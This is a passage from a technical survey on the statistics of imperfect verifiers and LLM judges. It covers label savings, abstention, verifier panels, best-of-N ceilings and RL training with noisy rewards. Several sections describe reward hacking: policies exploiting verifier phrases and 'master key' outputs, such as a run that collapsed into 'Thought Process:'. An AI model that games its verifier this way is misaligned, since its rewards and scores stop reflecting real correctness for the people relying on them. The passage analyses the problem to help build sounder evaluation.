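The corrected pass rate does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate error rates and ignores how many of the labelled outputs were correct. Ignoring that share helps if the labels come from an older or easier set. Lee and colleagues show that if the error rates are the same in the labelled set and the test set, the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between them, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance of the unweighted version in terms of the verifier's error rates, so a team with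 rough estimates of those rates can calculate the margin of error before paying for labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many labels a verifier can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between labels and verdicts, $n$ labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels alone. They prove that no unbiased method can do better if the labelled outputs are a random sample and the method uses only the labels and verdicts. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.48, so 200 labels are worth about 385.

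A judge saves fewer labels on the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to evaluate. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose the verifier in the running example scores a model that is right 90% of the time. The verifier's verdicts are then right 89% of the time, and 200 labels combined with these verdicts are only as informative as 291 labels alone. The verifier rejects 17% of the outputs, and more than half of the rejected outputs are correct.

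In tests on the question-answering benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but on MMLU it still stayed below a factor of two for a model stronger than the judge. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it also applies to a late-2026 model that is better than every available judge.

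The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, for example because the verifier has an answer key. If the verifier has a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.02, and the model it judges is right half of the time, each label is worth more than eight labels used without the verifier.

A high rate of agreement with people does not guarantee any saving, because when most outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts most outputs at random can also agree with people most of the time.

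Two later methods use more information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot responses and found that it agreed with people on only 68.34% of them. The method trains a classifier to predict the pairs on which GPT-5.2 and people will agree, and uses GPT-5.2's verdicts only for those pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's TPR and FPR into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and can treat different kinds of output separately. Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not rule out saving more labels with such extra information, but when they tested splitting outputs into groups, a judge rarely saved more than half of the labels for the strongest models.

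### Judging only the confident cases

A corrected pass rate doesn't help someone who has to act on individual verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a stronger judge. Each judge predicts which of two responses most people prefer. To measure a judge's confidence, Jung et al. give it example preferences from several annotators in turn and average the probabilities it assigns to each response.

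The remaining step is to choose the confidence threshold above which a verdict counts. Suppose the user wants at most 10% of these verdicts to disagree with people. Jung and colleagues start from a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the disagreement rate from a labelled calibration set, and they stop before the limit exceeds 10%. The numbers here are invented:

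| Confidence threshold | Pairs judged | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% |

The procedure chooses 0.90, although the observed rate at 0.85 is also below 10%. The fixed order also matters, because someone who tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the most convenient one could easily pick one that looked good by chance.

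With these settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold that keeps the true disagreement rate at or below 10%. The guarantee does not cover individual verdicts, and it requires the calibration cases and the later cases to be independent draws from the same source.

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration pairs and 1,000 random splits of the data. The judges gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4 with a threshold set from the observed rate alone gave verdicts on 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

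Escalation can also save money. For a target of 80% agreement on chatbot responses, a sequence of two cheap models and GPT-4 gave verdicts on 77.6% of pairs, at about a fifth of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair. But with a target of 85% and five simulated annotators per judge, escalation cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 verdict on each pair. People still need to judge the pairs left without a verdict, which tend to be harder and to produce more disagreement among people.

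Several newer methods offer different guarantees. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities, so that a preference for one position lowers the judge's confidence. For an error limit of 10%, its rule requires nine correct verdicts in the calibration set for every wrong one, plus ten more. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, coverage was 54% on MT-Bench and 94% on RewardBench, with error rates just under 10% on both. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the error rate can exceed the limit with an unlucky set.

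*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to judging factual answers when there is no answer key. If the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if its confidence is still low. The main version of the method chooses the best pair of thresholds without correcting for how many pairs it tries, so its guarantee does not strictly cover the chosen pair. A more conservative version makes that correction. For choices among more than two responses, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the best response, then picks a winner only if it can certify the choice.

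A user needs to check what the percentage in such a guarantee refers to. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) doesn't count abstentions as errors and applies its limit to all pairs, so a judge that ruled on only 20% of pairs could be wrong on half of those and still meet a limit of 10%. When wrong outputs are rare, a verifier can have high accuracy or meet a limit on wrong verdicts and still have a high false positive rate (FPR), so a team that needs a low FPR has to measure it separately.

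### Panels in which every verifier must accept

A team can also require every verifier in a panel to accept an output. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the panel's false positive rate is the product of the individual rates. Two verifiers with rates of 20% and 10% would together accept 2% of wrong outputs. In the worst case, the first verifier also accepts every wrong output that the second accepts, and the panel's rate is 10%. If the team doesn't know how the errors overlap, the lowest upper bound it can guarantee is the smallest individual rate.

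Real panels usually fall between these extremes. If two verifiers each have a false positive rate of 20%, the chance that both accept an incorrect output is 4% if their errors are independent and 20% in the worst case. With a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's judges, it is about 10%. Requiring both to accept also rejects more correct outputs. If each verifier has a TPR of 0.9, the pair accepts between 80% and 90% of correct outputs.

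Majority voting has a weaker worst-case guarantee. Suppose three verifiers each accept 20% of wrong outputs, and each pair both accept a separate 10%. The majority vote then accepts 30% of wrong outputs, more than any single verifier does.

The best way to estimate how often a panel accepts wrong outputs is to run all its members on the same labelled wrong outputs and treat the panel as one verifier. If the panel accepts none of 150 wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 2%, regardless of how its members' errors overlap.

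### Why these limits fail against an adversary

These limits apply only to outputs from the source that the tester sampled. If a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, but wrong answers from that source rarely contain it, a 1% limit on the false positive rate can be correct for that source. The rate rises to 100% once an attacker or a policy in training uses the phrase in every answer.

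The pass-rate correction can then be far off. In the training run that collapsed into "Thought Process:", the judge accepted about 90% of responses that contained no answer. With the running example's error rates, the corrected accuracy of those responses would be (0.9 − 0.2)/0.7, or 100%.

Abstention helps only if the verifier is unsure when it is being fooled. Jung and colleagues tested their method on responses from models absent from the calibration set, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. But nobody had optimised those responses to fool the judges. *SCOPE* lists strategic behaviour by models among the things that may weaken its guarantee. The worst-case limit for panels allows for any overlap between the verifiers' errors, but not for outputs chosen to fool all of them.

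A team can draw a new sample after training and calculate a new bound on the verifier's error rate that is valid for the policy at that point. Resampling doesn't work against an attacker who changes the output after every rejection, because no earlier sample represents the next attempt.

### Guarantees that hold for every input

For some tasks, a fixed program is guaranteed to reject every wrong answer, wherever it comes from. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, with the numbers 3 and −2 as evidence. The program checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left side of that equation, so none can be larger than 6. If the model outputs 3 instead, no pair of numbers will pass the check, because adding multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

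*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that supply such evidence, called self-proving models, and describes a transformer trained to do so for greatest common divisors. The general setting is an interactive proof, in which the program can ask the model a series of follow-up questions, often random ones, before deciding whether to accept its answer. The program is sound with error $s$ if, for every original question, every wrong answer and every possible opponent, it accepts with probability at most $s$. The opponent may know the program's code and have unlimited computing power.

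| | Statistical limit | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs it covers | Those from the sampled source | All, including ones an attacker has optimised |
| Where chance comes in | Which outputs are in the sample | The program's own random questions |
| What it requires | Labelled outputs | A formal definition of a correct answer and a proof about the program |

Repetition also reduces errors more here than with a learned verifier, whose systematic errors persist no matter how many times it is run. If $s$ is one half, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent runs.

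Soundness limits only false positives. The rate at which a self-proving model gives correct answers that the program accepts is still an average over a distribution of questions, and training can improve it. If a model produces no valid evidence, the program accepts none of its answers, even if they are all correct.

The main limitation is scope. Amit and colleagues' verifier is a program that people write for one particular task, and that task needs an exact definition of a correct answer. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Checking can also be fast. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which proposes interactive proofs for AI safety, describes protocols whose checking time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. In *iSMC* (2026), a tool checks whether a formal model of a system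 has a required property and uses an interactive proof to prove its verdict to a separate verifier. But someone first has to write the system and the property in a formal language, and as with Lean, the proof doesn't show that they wrote down what they meant.

Using a language model as the verifier would lose the guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier performs every check exactly, whereas a language model may skip a check or misread the evidence. The requirement that D2 support the claim in the drug-trial summary, for example, has no formal definition, so we can put only a statistical limit on a verifier's errors in checking it.

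## Choosing among many candidate answers with an imperfect verifier

A system that can draw many answers to a question and return only one needs a rule for choosing. Rejection sampling returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, and best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N answers. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and can produce them all in parallel, while the number that rejection sampling draws depends on chance.

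Both give the verifier more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and the verifier has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects 100 wrong answers in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. After 500 wrong answers, that chance is over 99%. The result is the same if the verifier always accepts one particular kind of mistake and 1% of the model's wrong answers are of that kind. The result is different if the 1% is an average over questions, because a verifier that accepts every wrong answer to one question in 100, and none to the others, is wrong on 1% of questions however many answers it checks.

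### The ceiling on accuracy

Take a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$. Each new answer is correct and accepted with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$. Call the sum of the two $s$. Rejected answers have no effect on the result, so the answer that the system finally returns is correct with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot p/s$, which is the verifier's precision. More sampling makes it likelier that the system returns something, but not that what it returns is correct. If the system gives up after $N$ answers, its chance of success, as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes it, is

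$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

For the running example with one correct answer in ten, $s$ is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27:

| Limit on answers drawn | At least one is correct | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 33% | 67% | almost 0% |

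The second column shows how often the system would succeed with a perfect verifier. The gap between this and the actual success rate is small when the system draws few answers and the verifier has a low false positive rate (FPR). Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of success by at most $N$ times the FPR, where $N$ is the number of answers drawn. With five draws and an FPR of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points.

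A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling if the verifier gives scores. Each threshold has its own TPR and FPR, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. The curve runs from the point (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and the AUC is the area under the curve. Precision depends on the error rates only through their ratio $r = \text{TPR}/\text{FPR}$:

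$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + 1 - p}.$$

On the plot, $r$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point. As the threshold rises, both rates shrink towards zero and $r$ approaches the curve's slope at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this slope sets the limit on rejection sampling's accuracy.

The running example has had only one threshold so far. Suppose it lies on a curve with three other, invented points, and that one answer in ten is correct:

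| TPR | FPR | Ratio | Accuracy of the returned answer | Answers drawn on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% | 9.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.01 | 16 | 64% | 40 |
| 0.018 | 0.001 | 18 | 67% | 370 |

If the slope at the origin is 18, no threshold can give an accuracy above 1.8/(1.8 + 0.9), or 67%. An accuracy of 90% would need a slope of 81. The ceiling disappears only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, because a threshold just below those scores accepts only correct answers. But if a master key scores higher than every correct answer, the strictest thresholds accept only the master key, and accuracy falls to zero.

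### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Best-of-N has the same limit, as Dorner and colleagues also prove, but usually approaches it more slowly. With two answers, best-of-N succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and the verifier scores it higher:

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\cdot\text{AUC}.$$

The invented curve has an AUC of 0.89, which gives best-of-two an accuracy of 17%. Rejection sampling with a threshold that needs two answers on average gives 19%. At ten answers, best-of-N reaches 44% and rejection sampling 57%, and at 40 they reach 60% and 64%. Rejection sampling can stop early when it finds a good answer and keep sampling when the first answers are poor. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of answers if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. With a concave curve,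 increasing N also never lowers the accuracy of best-of-N. A fall in accuracy as N grows is therefore a sign that some wrong answers are getting the very highest scores.

At small budgets, the threshold has to be loose, so accuracy depends on how well the verifier recognises the worst answers. At large budgets, it depends on how well the verifier ranks the few answers with the highest scores. Performance at one end of the curve is a poor guide to performance at the other. In the invented example, the answers in the last row are so rare that only about 3% of samples of ten would contain one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the same results at small budgets are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as the budget grows, but it may stop rising immediately or still climb to 100%.

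Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The verifiers reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10. For each of a few questions, the researchers drew 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched the results of simulated runs. Both came from the same 1,000 answers, so the match confirms the formulas but doesn't show that a team could forecast accuracy from a smaller sample.

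On one GSM8K question, best-of-N was almost equally accurate with different verifiers when choosing among up to three answers, but its accuracy depended on the verifier when there were more. The same happened on the whole GSM8K test set. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good at choosing among a smaller model's answers at low budgets, but not at higher ones. Rejection sampling beat best-of-N at the same budget on both test sets, but the difference vanished at larger budgets.

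Dorner and colleagues also connect the ceiling to training. When a model is trained with the verifier's verdict as its reward, the output of the best possible policy approaches that of rejection sampling as the penalty for diverging from the starting model goes to zero. This suggests that a trained policy has a similar ceiling, at least while the verifier stays fixed.

### Stronger models and harder questions

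A better answering model raises the base rate, but its wrong answers can be harder for the verifier to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Its ratio of TPR to FPR could therefore be at most 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. On a question that either model gets right half of the time, at most 76% of the Llama-3.1-8B answers it accepted would be correct, and at most 55% of the Qwen3-32B answers. Nearly all of the 15 verifiers in the study rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the answering model was better, in tests of knowledge and of reasoning about texts as well as in mathematics.

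These verifiers rejected correct answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones, but Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between difficulty and the rejection of wrong answers. Rejecting more correct answers slows sampling, and it also lowers the ceiling unless the verifier rejects more wrong answers too. Hard questions therefore tend to combine a low base rate with a poor ratio. A larger verifier helps little there. In mathematics, balanced accuracy on hard problems levelled off at around 0.65 as the verifiers became more capable.

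Test suites show a similar effect. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much more extensive set as the oracle. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seem to report the opposite on the same benchmark, with weaker models producing more false positives. However, Iyengar measures false positives as a share of all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues measure them as a share of all passing programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, and all correct programs pass, Iyengar's rates imply that about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

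The second figure limits resampling. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the checks were wrong. The ceiling therefore applies to deterministic checks too, unless they have no false positives.

For verifiers that give scores, part of the problem may come from the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. This test was narrow because it compared only two models from one family. The adjustment also isn't possible for verifiers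 that output only "correct" or "incorrect".

### When selection still improves results

A weak verifier is still useful if its TPR exceeds its FPR, because an accepted answer is then more likely to be correct than a random one. With the running example's error rates, this probability rises by 3 percentage points if one answer in a hundred is correct, 23 points if one in ten is, 32 points if one in two is and 8 points if nine in ten are. Selection therefore helps most on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

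Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They measured the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepted. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, using GPT-4o as the verifier reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For strong answering models, and for very easy or very hard problems, the gains from verification were at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B. Kwok and colleagues found that better verification directly improves best-of-N selection on long agent tasks.

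A random choice of answer is an easy baseline for a verifier to beat. Another baseline that needs no verifier is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared majority voting with a learned verifier on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. With 32 answers per puzzle, the majority vote chose a wrong one on 24.7% of puzzles and the verifier on 3.1%. These figures cover only puzzles with both correct and wrong answers among the 32, because the selection method can't change the result on the others. Countdown also favours verifiers, since checking a solution takes only a few sums.

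A verifier may also beat the majority vote by solving the question itself instead of selecting well among the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these two effects in questions about videos. Some weak verifiers chose answers by their position instead of by the video, but in other cases selection brought real gains. On the TempCompass benchmark, a verifier built on a different model beat the majority vote by 7.94 points. If a verifier's advantage comes from solving the question, it could be used to answer directly, without generating candidates.

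The same method can succeed on one task and fail on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. The top-scoring answer was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for an answer selected with a single judge call.

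Asking more judges had the opposite pattern, barely changing results on MATH-500 but improving them on GPQA. On MATH-500, single judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls raised the two rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, which slightly lowered their ratio. On GPQA, the majority accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

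How many answers to draw also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the running example at a base rate of one in ten, two-thirds of the returned answers are wrong, so returning nothing is better if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts for four code-writing models, ignoring the compute used. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. Later attempts mostly go to the hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

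Iyengar recommends choosing the settings with a small labelled pilot that uses the actual model, verifier and kind of task. The method estimates the error rates and the spread of question difficulty from the pilot, then compares the settings. In tests on new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues, because the method only has to rank the settings. Its forecasts of actual success rates were less reliable, and a simple curve fit was more accurate for top-score selection on SWE-bench.

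The best threshold in those SWE-bench tests depended on how many patches the agent wrote. When it wrote only one, rejecting the patch if it scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other patch to submit when the verifier rejected a correct one. The method therefore used no verifier for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

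## How much verifier error training tolerates

When a verifier wrongly accepts an answer during selection, one user gets a wrong answer, but the same mistake during training makes the policy more likely to give similar answers. Training can still tolerate a high rate of random errors, where the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is less tolerant of errors that recur on the same questions.

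### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let $t_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier accepts correct answers with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR, so the expected reward is

$$E[r_i] = \text{FPR} + J\,t_i.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward $m$ from each reward. The constant FPR appears in both and cancels, as Gupta and Joshi point out, which leaves

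$$E[r_i - m] = J\,(t_i - \bar t),$$

where $\bar t$ is the share of correct answers in the group. In the running example, $J$ is 0.7. If half of the answers are correct, they earn 0.9 on average, the wrong ones earn 0.2, and the group average is 0.55. Correct answers are then 0.35 above the average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier. The signal is 30% weaker but points the same way.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the strength of the training signal depends on more than $J$. In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and $a$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. When half of the answers are correct, this gap is 1.41, which is 30% below the 2 that a perfect verifier would give. When one in ten is correct, the gap is 1.58, which is 53% below the perfect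 verifier's 3.33. The same verifier therefore weakens the signal more on hard questions.

Rad and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML 2026 conference, turned this into a prediction about a whole training run. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, which depends on a single parameter $z$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A training step changes $z$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)J/\sigma$, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Together these give

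$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so its sign decides the outcome. If $J$ is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If $J$ is zero, accuracy only drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it falls towards zero. Noise with a positive $J$ changes how long training takes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". At $J = 0.5$ they expect training to need roughly twice as many steps. No verifier can help if $p$ is zero, because the policy then never produces a correct answer to reward.

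This result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, accuracy levels off where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. A smaller $J$ keeps that level closer to the starting model's accuracy, so random errors also lower the final accuracy.

### Code experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program the model wrote, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem and no drift penalty. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

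| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The verifier with $J = 0.7$ has the same error rates as the running example, and training with it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from perfect verdicts. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is steeper than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues say this may be because a worsening model writes responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero, even if they were heading for a correct answer.

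At $J = 0.3$, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The division by the standard deviation can explain this. If the model had a 12.8% chance of solving each problem, then in groups of eight the average advantage of correct programs would exceed that of wrong ones by 2.26 with perfect verdicts, by 0.75 with only false negatives and by 0.60 with only false positives. By symmetry, false negatives do more harm once most answers are correct, so random false positives are worse only on hard questions. The theory also predicts that false negatives do more harm late in training, when the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the verifier makes no false negatives and only as $1/t$ if it makes some.

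All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether they would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether noisy runs catch up, using two small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic, and the accuracy gap persisted even with many more answers per question. This doesn't refute the theory, in which recovery comes from more training steps rather than more answers per question. But it does mean a team can't count on extra compute to make up for a poor verifier.

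### Flipping whole questions or single answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. They reversed the verdicts on all four of the model's answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, $J$ was 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. With 50% reversed, training failed, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$.

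Most of the improvement required hardly any information about correctness, so this result shows less tolerance of verifier error than it appears to. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and its score peaked at 70.21%. Training with correct verdicts therefore scored about 5.6 points higher than training with phrase rewards, and reversing 40% of the verdicts lost 3.8 of those points.

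The results also depend on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo, and suggests that Qwen2.5 may have seen the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes the tolerance mainly to how well the model could already do the task, because random rewards also improved performance on some logic tasks. Under either explanation, a model that improves with almost any reward is a poor test of how accurate a verifier needs to be.

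Lv and colleagues reversed the results for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to matter little. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested both kinds of error, using Qwen3 8B and the programming benchmark MBPP, where the reward is the share of three unit tests that a program passes. Reversing every result for a group of eight programs did little damage. Late in training, the score was within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 with up to 20% of groups reversed, and 2 points below it with 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

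Errors that affected single programs or single tests did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the best score was 0.891 for errors on whole groups, 0.864 for single programs and 0.854 for single tests, compared with 0.900 without errors. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

In GRPO, the effect of verifier errors depends on whether they hit a whole group of answers at once or each answer separately. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so if this happens with probability $e$, the expected advantage is $(1-2e)A_i$. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and $e$ is 10%. The correct answer's expected advantage drops from 2.65 to 2.12. If the verifier instead has a 10% chance of erring on each answer independently, it has a 52% chance of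 accepting at least one of the seven wrong answers. When it does, the correct answer usually has to share the reward. Averaged over all cases, the correct answer's expected advantage drops to 1.86. Both verifiers have a $J$ (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.8, so the error rates alone do not determine how much the policy learns.

Random flips are a simplification of real verifier error. The same study also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The study did only one training run with each judge, so the comparison can't show which of the smaller judge's errors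 caused the decline.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied keys containing mistakes the model itself tends to make. Researchers had previously trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers, found little harm, and concluded that training tolerates bad labels. Zhu and Kang checked those labels with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and some manual inspection, and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

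They removed these and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The model did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Every share of wrong keys lowered accuracy, but smaller shares lowered it less, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

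The damage was larger when the model had several attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the model trained on wrong keys did better than the untrained model, but with more attempts it did up to 6.1 points worse. Its training rewards were 149% higher than with correct keys because it already tended to give the answers that the wrong keys rewarded. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens existing mistakes and the model stops exploring alternatives.

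These results and those of Lv and colleagues are closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed. Zhu and Kang lost over 3 points there with half of the keys wrong, although they used a different model. The important difference is whether the errors average out. With fresh random flips at a rate below 50%, $J$ is positive on every question when averaged over repeated encounters. (The results that Lv and colleagues plot cover 150 steps of 128 questions, too few to go through their 57,000 questions even once, so the model had no chance to learn a particular wrong answer.)

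If a question's answer key is wrong, $J$ can be negative every time that question is used. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If that wrong answer is the key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.5. If one key in ten is like this and the rest are right, the average $J$ is still 0.85, even though training pushes the policy toward a wrong answer on a tenth of the questions.

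*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a label affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. If no answer matches a wrong label, every answer in the group gets a reward of zero, so the model loses a training question but learns nothing false. This does not explain why accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model when Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random whole numbers, which the model should rarely match.

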